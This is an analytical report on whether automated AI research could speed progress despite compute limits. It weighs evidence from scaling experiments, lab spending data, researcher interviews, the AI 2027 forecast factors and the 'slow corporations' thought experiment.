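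van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to make progress on one of those benchmarks, GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. They gave the small models hints, such as part of a worked solution or help from a stronger model in choosing each word. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, in much the same way as they rise with model size. The team could therefore fit one formula to both and use it to predict the score of a large model with no hints.

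With hints, models trained with at most 10^20 operations were enough to forecast the GSM8K score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several benchmarks and families of models, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This is good evidence that ingenuity can relax a limit that looked fundamental. But the forecasts were about larger models from the same family, not which of two competing methods would work better. Researchers also have to know which ability to test for, and they need worked solutions or a model that already has that ability.

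Judgement helps least with interactions that appear only at scale. It can still help when the effect changes gradually, like the shrinking advantage of the new optimisers, because tests at several sizes reveal the trend. But some problems appear suddenly. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods became unstable only after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and the SmolLM3 team found its problem only after a trillion tokens. An experienced researcher may suspect that a change is risky and test it at an intermediate size first, but if small runs show no trace of a problem, extrapolating from them can't reveal it, and researchers still need a larger run.

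### When smaller runs make a project faster

When waiting is the bottleneck, smaller runs speed up a project only if they also finish sooner. A ladder of small models has an advantage here because a team can launch every size in one round and wait only for the slowest.

Stopping weak runs early saves compute but not necessarily time. Suppose that training fills each twelve-hour round in the earlier example of a project with 600 runs in 30 rounds on 2,500 GPUs. If the team trains all 20 runs in a round for 20% of their length and then continues only the best one, it uses 76% less compute. The project still takes 360 hours if each new round has to wait for the best run's final result.

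To save time, the team must act on the forecast before the chosen run finishes. It could launch the next round after 2.4 hours while that run continues in the background. If designing the next round takes no time, the 30 rounds would take 72 hours, and the last run would finish about ten hours later. But if a forecast is wrong, the team may have built several more rounds on it before finding out.

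## What the historical record and laboratory data show

Few controlled tests come close to the size of a leading laboratory's runs. The historical record covers the advances behind the largest models, and company accounts now give some idea of what laboratories spend on experiments. But nobody designed this record to answer questions about research, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

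### Whether the largest advances needed large runs

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a study by Josephson and four colleagues at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago. They reviewed successive versions of well-documented language models from about 2017 onwards, including the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek families, and sorted the algorithmic advances into two groups. They called an advance compute-independent if its benefits appeared in small models and lasted as the models grew. They called it compute-dependent if it did little for small models, or even made them worse, and helped only with a lot of compute.

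The team then tried some of these advances on a model with 165 million parameters, about a ninth the size of the full GPT-2. They measured each one's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the model would need to reach the same loss without the advance. Three compute-independent advances had a combined gain of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which the team had classified as compute-dependent, had a gain of 1, meaning no improvement. Josephson gives the Transformer a gain of 10 to 50 at large scale.

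He estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. If so, a software intelligence explosion is harder than it might seem, because researchers with a fixed supply of chips would struggle to find and check the advances that matter most.

The team's own experiments do little to support this conclusion. The team trained models at only one size, which can't show how a gain changes with size. The only compute-dependent advance they tested was multi-query attention, which is meant to save memory when a finished model generates text, not to lower the loss. Josephson acknowledges that the classification relied partly on the literature and that the study left out reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the Transformer and its derivatives, so the 99% figure depends heavily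 on one invention.

Josephson's other example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on better chips. He argues that DeepSeek's most valuable techniques work best at scale. But this comparison covers only final runs, not the compute DeepSeek needed to find those techniques.

### Discovering, predicting and confirming

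Critics of the study replied that its own leading examples came from small training runs. The Transformer, multi-query attention and mixture-of-experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token) all first appeared in papers whose final runs used about 10^19 operations. A single H100 at 40% of its peak speed could do that in seven hours. The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly ten million times as much compute. The inventors probably noticed the benefits in even smaller runs, perhaps with 5 to 100 times less compute than the final ones.

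This is a strong reply to the claim that researchers need large runs to discover such ideas. But a laboratory also has to predict how much an idea will help at the size it cares about, and then confirm the prediction. Discovery may take one small run that beats the baseline, while prediction usually takes runs at several sizes. Confirmation takes a large run, although a laboratory willing to accept the risk can use the final run it already planned.

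Researchers could predict the main benefit of multi-query attention, lower memory use, without running any experiments. In each layer, a standard Transformer with 32 attention heads stores 32 sets of numbers for every token it has read, while multi-query attention stores one set that all the heads share. Each set consists of a key and a value. If the model has 40 layers, each key and each value contains 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes, then a text of 10,000 tokens takes about 6.6 gigabytes with the standard design and 0.2 with multi-query attention. Researchers need experiments only to find out whether sharing makes the model's answers worse.

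The critics' examples may still make research look too easy. All three are famous successes, and a very large improvement is easier to notice in a small run than a 5% improvement. A run of 10^19 operations was also a much bigger undertaking in 2017 than it is today. In a review of software progress, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, describing many innovations that look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ideas like these rarely become famous, so a list of published advances can't show how often results from small runs fail to hold at large scale.

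### Gains that grow with scale

The XLab team classified advances as dependent on compute or not, but dependence can also be a matter of degree. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the degree of dependence by training Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the amounts of compute typical in 2017, the gap was about 77-fold. Other changes, including the choice between two common optimisers and later refinements to the Transformer, helped by about the same factor at every size.

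In Epoch AI's account of these results, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If the advantage follows a power law, it grows about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Training the same Transformer with 1,000 times as much compute would then increase its advantage 18-fold, even without any new discoveries.

Much of what looks like steady invention could come from this effect. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from the switch to the Transformer and "Chinchilla" rebalancing, which gives models more training data relative to their size. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and at 10^17 for LSTMs, so this is a huge extrapolation. Epoch AI also thinks that better data explains a large share of recent progress, since models improved over the previous year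 without much growth in training compute.

These results are encouraging for anyone hoping to use less compute per run. Gundlach and colleagues used runs that were tiny by modern standards, but could still see that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, and roughly how fast. Researchers can therefore sometimes discover an advance with small runs even if it delivers its full benefit only in large ones.

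But the results also suggest that progress would slow if training runs stopped growing, because existing advances would no longer become more valuable each year. None of the three savings would remove this limit, since even a laboratory with perfect research taste would have to replace the lost gains with new discoveries.

### How an assumption about run size reverses the answer

Whitfill and Wu looked at what companies bought rather than what they invented. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, which gives 27 observations of one company in one year. If chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy many more chips per researcher. Whitfill and Wu estimated the strength of this response with the equation

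ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope σ is the elasticity of substitution. The estimate is 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

They then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for:

E = x × K/K_train

Here K_train is the company's training compute, and x describes how well researchers can extrapolate. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run is just as informative, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

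A simple example shows why the answer changes so much. Suppose the price of compute falls to a sixth of its previous level relative to wages, and a company with the same number of researchers increases both its research compute and the size of its largest training runs 100-fold. The elasticity is the logarithm of the change in runs per researcher, divided by the logarithm of the fall in the cost of a run relative to wages.

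| How much larger a useful run becomes | Runs per researcher | Cost of a run relative to wages | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No larger | 100 times as many | One sixth | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 10 times as many | 1.7 times as high | No possible value |
| 100 times, like the largest runs | Unchanged | 17 times as high | 0 |

The company's spending is the same in every row. If useful runs stay the same size, experiments have become cheap and the company buys far more of them, as it would if experiments could replace researchers. If useful runs must grow along with the largest ones, experiments have become very expensive, but the company still buys just as many per researcher, as it would if experiments were indispensable.

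The middle row doesn't fit this model, because the company buys more experiments per researcher even though experiments have become relatively more expensive. Something else must have increased its demand for experiments, such as a change in the kind of research it does.

The two estimates differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about compute per run. The first assumes that a useful run stays the same size as the frontier advances, and the second assumes that it grows in proportion. If extrapolation improves, the truth would lie somewhere in between, but Whitfill and Wu treat x as constant. Neither estimate is evidence for or against small runs being enough, because each assumes an answer to that question.

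The data have serious problems too. Whitfill and Wu had no data on the four companies' research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the second estimate depends only on how headcount changed. If, after allowing for training compute, headcount had not responded to relative prices, the estimate would have been zero. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

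The first estimate isn't very stable either. It drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89, just below one, would make researchers and compute weak complements. The difference from one isn't statistically significant, though.

### Whether scarce near-frontier runs have held back progress

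Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, argues from history against the near-frontier view. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

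Suppose the supply of compute triples every year while the size of the largest run quadruples. After ten years, there is enough compute for 94% fewer runs at 1% of the size of the largest run. If progress needed these runs in fixed proportion, it would have almost stopped by then.

Critics reply that the remaining experiments became much larger in absolute terms. Josephson notes that leading laboratories now call an experiment on hundreds of H100s small, though it would have been an enormous amount of computing only a few years ago. He thinks runs of this size are large enough to reveal most advances that depend on compute.

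Experiments seem to have grown in absolute terms but shrunk relative to the largest training runs. Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute went into developing 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that the requirements of the compute-intensive ones doubled each year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew even faster.

Davidson's argument works well against the idea that a useful experiment must always use some fixed share of the largest run's compute. It is weaker if each new kind of advance shows up only in runs above a certain absolute size. For example, training GPT-2 to reason by rewarding correct answers would probably have achieved little, because the model was too weak to learn from it. The growing supply of compute kept making new advances like this possible, so progress could continue even as near-frontier runs became scarcer. If the supply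 stopped growing, progress could still slow down.

Davidson also replies that better algorithms let a smaller run produce a model of the same ability, so a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could still reach new thresholds. How far this helps depends on whether the algorithms save as much compute in small runs as in large ones. The Transformer saves much less in small runs, so thresholds may fall more slowly than estimates from large models suggest.

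Progress may also have slowed at times. In Epoch AI's review, estimates of how fast better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability vary from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some of the methods assume a constant rate, so they couldn't detect a moderate slowdown. Davidson's argument is therefore good evidence against a strict bottleneck, but it doesn't rule out a partial one.

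OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a private collection of its own code. Using these data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. But a model's loss also falls when it trains with more compute or better data, and OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The acceleration is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if compute stayed constant.

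### How laboratories divide their compute

Company spending gives a rough idea of how many near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research and development (R&D) spending when they went public. They estimated the cost of the runs that produced each company's released models and divided it by the company's total R&D compute spending. The last column of the table extends their results to show how many runs the rest of the money could pay for if each cost 1% as much as all the final runs combined.

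| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Affordable runs at 1% of that amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About 940 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About 710 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About 340 |

The true numbers of experiments this size are lower, because the rest of the money also pays for smaller tests, generating training data, and models the company never releases. The final-run shares are uncertain too, since Denain and Wu had to estimate chip prices and how efficiently each company used its chips. They also note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so experiments' share of computing is smaller than their share of spending.

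A company that can copy what others have learned should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. The SmolLM3 project fits it well, since its main run took 63% of the GPU-hours that Hugging Face counted.

These figures cast further doubt on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is a third of training compute. OpenAI seems to have spent about nine times as much on other R&D as on final runs in the same year. Part of the difference may come from what counts as training, and a constant error wouldn't affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates. But the ratio isn't constant, since it is almost three times as high at OpenAI as at MiniMax.

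The number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford can also change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Even if near-frontier experiments are sized relative to the larger GPT-4.5 run, OpenAI could afford almost twice as many as a year earlier, and more if chips became cheaper. The decline that Davidson describes had reversed for at least one leading laboratory, so its recent progress isn't evidence that progress continues when these experiments become scarcer.

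Anthropic's figures suggest something similar. Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $250 million at the midpoints of Denain and Wu's assumptions about chips. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it for R&D. Half of the $8.9 billion would pay for about 18 runs of 10^26 operations in six months, or 1,800 runs at 1% of the size. This estimate is rough because Anthropic uses different chips and its largest models may have needed more compute.

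Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. His figures for operations cover the training of released models but not the experiments behind them, so they don't show that researchers can do without much compute. A laboratory could use a lot of compute on large experiments to find a recipe that needs little for the final run.

### Why these data reveal little about rounds

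Spending depends on the number of runs multiplied by the compute per run, so we can't tell from it how a laboratory arranged its runs in time. In the earlier example, 600 runs of 1,000 GPU-hours each cost the same in 30 rounds as in 15. We also can't separate the number of runs from their size, because a laboratory that spends $1 billion on experiments could be running a few large ones or a great many small ones.

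The length of a project puts an upper limit on its number of rounds. If a project lasted six months and each round took at least 12 hours, it can't have had more than about 365 rounds, but it could have had only ten. Idle chips might offer another clue, since waiting between runs can leave chips idle. But so can failed jobs and debugging, and another team's experiments can hide the waiting by filling the gaps.

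Some discoveries depend on earlier ones. For example, multi-query attention (2019) modifies the attention mechanism in the Transformer (2017), so it had to come later. But we can't tell from the two-year gap how quickly a determined team could have taken both steps. Published papers also rarely describe the failed experiments along the way or which result led to which idea.

To count rounds, outsiders would need to know when each run started and which earlier results its designers used. Start times alone aren't enough, because experiments launched on successive days may be unrelated.

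Laboratories have begun to publish more about their research, but not how many experimental runs it takes, how large they are, or how often one has to wait for another. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much R&D AI systems perform, how well people oversee them, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, AI-driven work used about 12% of its R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These categories describe only who did the work and what it was for.

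### Experiments that could separate the causes

Even with more detailed records, cause and effect would be hard to separate. METR attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. But if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a reason to buy more chips for them, so labour and compute grow together. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute. The estimated contributions of labour and compute therefore depend heavily on the model used to separate them.

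Whitfill and Wu plan to measure the elasticity with randomised trials. One proposed design randomly assigns researchers different compute budgets and compares their software progress. Random assignment matters because, in ordinary data, the teams with the most chips may also have the best researchers or the most promising projects.

If researchers with a quarter of the compute achieved almost as much, it would show that judgement can replace a lot of computing. Records of their experiments would also show whether they had run fewer experiments, smaller ones, or both. To measure the value of rounds, the trial would also have to vary how often researchers saw their results.

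A separate proposal is to test how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. To correct the bias towards famous successes, researchers would have to choose the algorithms before knowing which work at scale, and report the failures too. They could also vary the algorithms and the training data separately, to measure how much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. Epoch AI similarly suggests testing individual advances at larger scales than Gundlach and colleagues could afford.

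Randomised trials could start with small models and modest budgets, but their results might not apply to research at a leading laboratory. Testing whether ideas carry over to frontier models requires training runs of that size, which only a handful of companies can afford.

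## What researchers and forecasters estimate

Nobody has run such trials yet, so most estimates of what better researchers could save come from asking people who do AI research or forecast its progress. Their answers differ enormously, and the questions rarely distinguish a shortage of chips from time spent waiting for results.

### Five interviews about a 900-fold increase in labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) has the most detailed answers. In March 2024, its interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company and that every copy thought 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour, but the copies would be no more skilled than the people they replaced. Compute would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would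 have extra chips to run on.

The researchers estimated how long several years of normal progress would take in this scenario. Most also estimated the effect of each of four improvements separately, though some answered partly in words. The last column of the table converts their answers about overall progress into multiples of the normal pace. The other columns show how much faster a project's experiments would finish, except that the figures for better priorities show how much faster the whole project would finish.

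| Researcher | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments | No bugs | Better priorities | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% | 30% | 20% | 1.5–3 times |
| 2 | Less than no bugs | More than no bugs | 1.5–2 times | Similar to no bugs | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 2–4 times | 10 times | 2–5 times | 10–100 times | 20 times |
| 4 | 2–5 times | "Massively" faster | 2–5 times | Little effect | 2.5–10 times |
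| 5 | 10–15% | 15–20% | 5% | 5% | 3–10 times |

The estimates for smaller experiments range from 5% to tenfold, which may partly reflect different kinds of research. The interviewees noted that small experiments are already standard and often take longer to code than to run, so shrinking them further would save little time. One also warned that some techniques, such as generative adversarial networks (in which two networks train against each other), work only with a lot of compute. A team could partly get around this by looking for the smallest scale at which an experiment is still informative.

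They disagreed about better design for more basic reasons. One thought many people already choose experiments well, and noise in the results limits how well anyone could choose. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than all others, in which case choosing better could help a great deal.

Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, which could mean either the throughput limit or the latency limit. One described a backlog of experiments waiting to run, which suggests a shortage of chips. The interviewers didn't ask whether the copies could manage with fewer rounds, so the table has no estimate of that saving.

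The interviewers spoke to only five people, whom they found through their professional networks. The interviewers think the answers best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews also took place more than two years before AI models outperformed human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of research taste.

### Wider surveys of opinion

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, held in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 of the interviews and data in five. Some interviewees saw the compute shortage as an engineering problem that more building would solve, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth.

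Fifteen of them distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can easily produce many of both. A PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical rather than what is exceptional. If so, a laboratory that skips experiments based on AI predictions could miss the most valuable ideas.

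In a study by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People inside the companies have seen more of the recent progress, but sceptics pointed out that the companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate it. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the study gives no estimates of how much faster research would go.

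In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated how likely it is that AI will soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts on forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records. These figures are consistent with the interviews, where even the most cautious researcher expected progress to be 1.5 to 3 times as fast, because the interviewees assumed full automation and the forecasters had to allow for the chance that it won't happen in time.

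### The factors in the AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland made their takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company automates its own research. They estimated how much two kinds of AI system would accelerate progress. A superhuman coder is as good as the best engineer at writing and running experiments, but people still choose most of the experiments. A superhuman researcher does the whole job as well as the best human researcher. In both cases the company has 30 times as many AI workers as human researchers, and each AI worker is 30 times as fast as a human.

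For each system, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways it would help, guessed a range for each, and multiplied the ranges together. They didn't sort these factors by the kind of saving, so the last column of the table is this report's interpretation.

| Factor | Superhuman coder | Further gain with a superhuman researcher | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most urgent project | 1.5–3 | 1.5–3 | None of the three, but gives one project more chips |
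| Smaller experiments | 1.2–2 | 1.5–3 | Less compute per run |
| Fewer bugs and earlier stopping | 1.2–2 | 1.5–3 | Less compute per run, fewer repeated runs |
| Experiments that test more at once | 1.1–1.5 | 1.1–1.5 | Fewer runs, perhaps fewer rounds |
| Better taste from more researchers | Not counted | 2–8 | Fewer runs, perhaps fewer rounds |
| Better taste from abler researchers | Not counted | 1.5–5 | Fewer runs, perhaps fewer rounds |
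| Shared blind spots | 0.8–1 | 0.3–1 | A loss, because copies make the same mistakes |

The coder's factors combine to 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on a forecast of 5. Multiplying that 5 by the researcher's additional factors gives 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900.

Most of the additional gain comes from choosing experiments better. At the middle of their ranges, the two factors for taste in choosing experiments multiply to about 11, while the two for smaller experiments multiply to 3.3. No factor specifically covers needing fewer rounds, although Kokotajlo and Lifland expect waiting time and scarce hardware to bring sharply diminishing returns unless the choice of experiments improves. Better taste reduces the waiting only if it reduces the number of rounds, not just the number of runs in each.

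### Three methods and two very different answers

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought 417 was too high, so they also estimated the superhuman researcher's effect in two other ways.

Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a company whose staff all work 30 times as fast but have the same chips, so they have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. To estimate how much this would slow them down, they informally polled six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because frontier research depends more on compute, then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. (Their formula actually gives 26%.) Thirty times 22% is a speedup of about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, and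 by about a half for the shared blind spots of identical copies, which gave an overall speedup of 26.

This method leaves out the latency limit. A person with a tenth of the usual compute can still start a small 12-hour run in the evening and read the result in the morning. The same run would feel like 15 days to a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast, no matter how many chips the company had.

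The other method starts with the five interviewees' direct answers about overall pace, which have a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because about half of AI progress comes from using more training compute, so software has to improve about twice as fast to produce that overall pace. They then multiplied by 2.5 to account for better researchers and got 24.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 2.5 comes from a survey of eight of their friends who work or used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median respondent thought a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best researcher would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by people as good as the median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root because a real company already has some of its best people. Respondents attributed a factor of 3.25 to experiment choice alone, but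 they weren't asked whether the best researchers need fewer runs, smaller runs or fewer rounds.

The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates use the same factor of 2.5 and have wide 90% intervals, from 8 to 139 and from 5 to 112. The second estimate also has no discount for shared blind spots. The interviewees imagined copies of every employee, who would be as varied as the original staff, whereas superhuman researchers would mostly be copies of one another. With the same discount as the first estimate, the second would be about 12.

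Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25 as their forecast, and they have since published a new model, the AI Futures Model.

### Why multiplied factors come out too high

The figure of 417 is the product of eight factors, so small errors in each can compound into a large one. It is 16 times the figure of 26, and overestimating each factor by about 41% would explain the difference. The other two methods involve fewer separate guesses and start from people's judgements about how much a shortage of compute would slow a whole company or project.

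The gain from a single factor can also be limited. In the earlier example, a laboratory that moves all its chips to its best team gives that team five times as many. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast counts a gain of up to 3 times from moving chips at the coder stage and up to 3 times more at the researcher stage. Multiplied together, these could reach 9 times, more than the extra chips alone could achieve in that example.

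Different factors may also include the same saving, so that it is counted twice. Suppose a team plans 100 equal runs, of which 80 will fail. If it stops every failure after 20% of the run, it uses the compute of 36 full runs, a reduction by a factor of 2.8. If it instead screens out three quarters of the failures before they start, it needs only 40 runs, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

A team that does both has 20 successful runs and 20 failures that it stops early, which together use as much compute as 24 full runs. This cuts compute by a factor of 4.2. Multiplying the two separate savings would give 6.9, which is too high because early stopping saves much less once most of the failures are gone. Even a team that avoided every failure through perfect judgment would cut compute by only a factor of five.

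The example applies to several factors in the forecast. Better taste, fewer bugs and earlier stopping all save compute by reducing the amount used on runs from which the team learns nothing. Other factors do multiply, such as needing fewer runs and using less compute in each.

But even a correct figure for the compute saved may overstate the speedup if the project also has to wait for rounds of experiments to finish. If the earlier project on 1,000 GPUs still needed its 30 twelve-hour rounds, a thousandfold saving in compute would make it only 1.7 times as fast.

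Kokotajlo and Lifland noticed a similar discrepancy in the interviews. The researchers' separate factors multiplied to about 14 on average, while their direct answers averaged about 5. Double counting could explain part of the gap, but the pattern varies from person to person. Researcher 3's factors multiply to at least 400, compared with a direct answer of 20. Researcher 1's multiply to 1.9, within the range of the direct answers. Researcher 5's multiply to about 1.5, below the direct answer of 3 to 10. The average of 14 therefore depends heavily on one or two people.

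The two kinds of answer also measure different things. Most of the factors measure how much sooner experiments would finish, while the direct answers cover all AI progress, including progress from larger training runs. When Kokotajlo and Lifland adjust the direct average to cover software alone, it rises from 5 to about 10, much closer to 14.

There could also be a psychological cause. *Medicine in words and numbers* describes a study in which people judged the probabilities of several possible diagnoses, exactly one of which was correct. Their estimates added up to more than 100%, and the excess was larger when the list spelled out more possibilities. Interviewers who name one improvement after another may inflate estimates in a similar way, but the study is only weak evidence about speedups because it was about probabilities.

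A reliable formula for how researchers and compute combine would reduce the need for this guesswork. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think it isn't clear what that formula would look like. The formula depends on how much additional intelligence is worth in research and on how AI systems differ from people. Researchers don't understand either well.

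### The argument from a slower company

Another approach is to imagine making researchers worse instead of better. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies. Each has ten million H100-years of compute in total, but their staff have very different amounts of time to use it.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
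|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Median at a leading company | A normal mix | Among the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp represents a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp represents the same company with AI researchers who work 50 times as fast, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year.

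Greenblatt and Lifland expect SlowCorp to achieve very little, and guess that NormalCorp would match its total progress in at most a tenth of a year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that slower staff would severely hold back a company, but that faster staff would hardly help it, has to explain why extra speed stops mattering at just the speed of today's researchers.

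One possible explanation is that a company already has roughly the right balance between staff and chips, so losing staff hurts more than gaining them helps. Similarly, a wheat farm would produce far less wheat with a hundredth of its usual water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much.

Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so there is no reason to think the present balance is special. They also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than us and no better at research than our median researchers. These aliens could also argue that faster researchers would hardly help them, and they would be wrong, because our own researchers are an example of the faster staff they have in mind. We can't easily tell whether we are in the same position.

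In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue for large speedups, partly on the grounds that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

This is quite a strong argument for compute savings. AutomatedCorp uses its chips at the same rate as NormalCorp, so if it makes a year of NormalCorp's progress in a twentieth of the time, it uses a twentieth of the compute. It must therefore need fewer runs, smaller runs, or both.

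The argument is much less informative about rounds, because Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore differences in how long the companies have for each run. Taken literally, their comparison would let AutomatedCorp spend five years training a single model on 50,000 H100s. A real company would have to do the same training in a tenth of a year, which is possible only if it can spread the run over 2.5 million H100s.

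One commenter thought this difference mattered. Ten times as many GPUs usually won't make a training run ten times as fast, so 500 million GPUs for a week are much less useful than 200,000 GPUs for 50 years. The commenter suggested giving every company 200,000 GPUs for 50 years and having SlowCorp's staff work one four-hour session a year. The staff would have about as much working time as before, but their experiments could run between sessions. The commenter expected this SlowCorp to achieve a lot more than the original, though still far less than AutomatedCorp.

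If so, the original SlowCorp fails partly because it has no time to run long experiments, and that part of its failure gives no reason to expect faster researchers to help. We could fix the comparison by giving SlowCorp imaginary chips that finish every run 50 times as fast, but then the argument would no longer account for time spent waiting for experiments.

Waiting for experiments matters a great deal at the speeds Greenblatt and Lifland have in mind. At 20 times the normal pace, a year's progress takes about 18 days. If every round takes at least 12 hours, a chain of experiments can have only 36 rounds in that time. A team that trains one small model a week would finish only two models. To reach that pace, the company would also need shorter rounds, fewer rounds, or enough independent lines of research.

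Another commenter thought SlowCorp would fail partly because AI companies have organised their work around today's balance of staff and compute. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per employee, and nobody knows how to run a company like that. With years to adapt, it might have automated far more of its testing and found ways to finish large runs in a day. The gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp would then be smaller, and the argument would support a smaller speedup for AutomatedCorp.

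### How thinking could replace waiting

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results. If a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, not 18, because the hour of shopping stays the same. But they argue that researchers, unlike shoppers, can use thought to reduce the part that takes longest.

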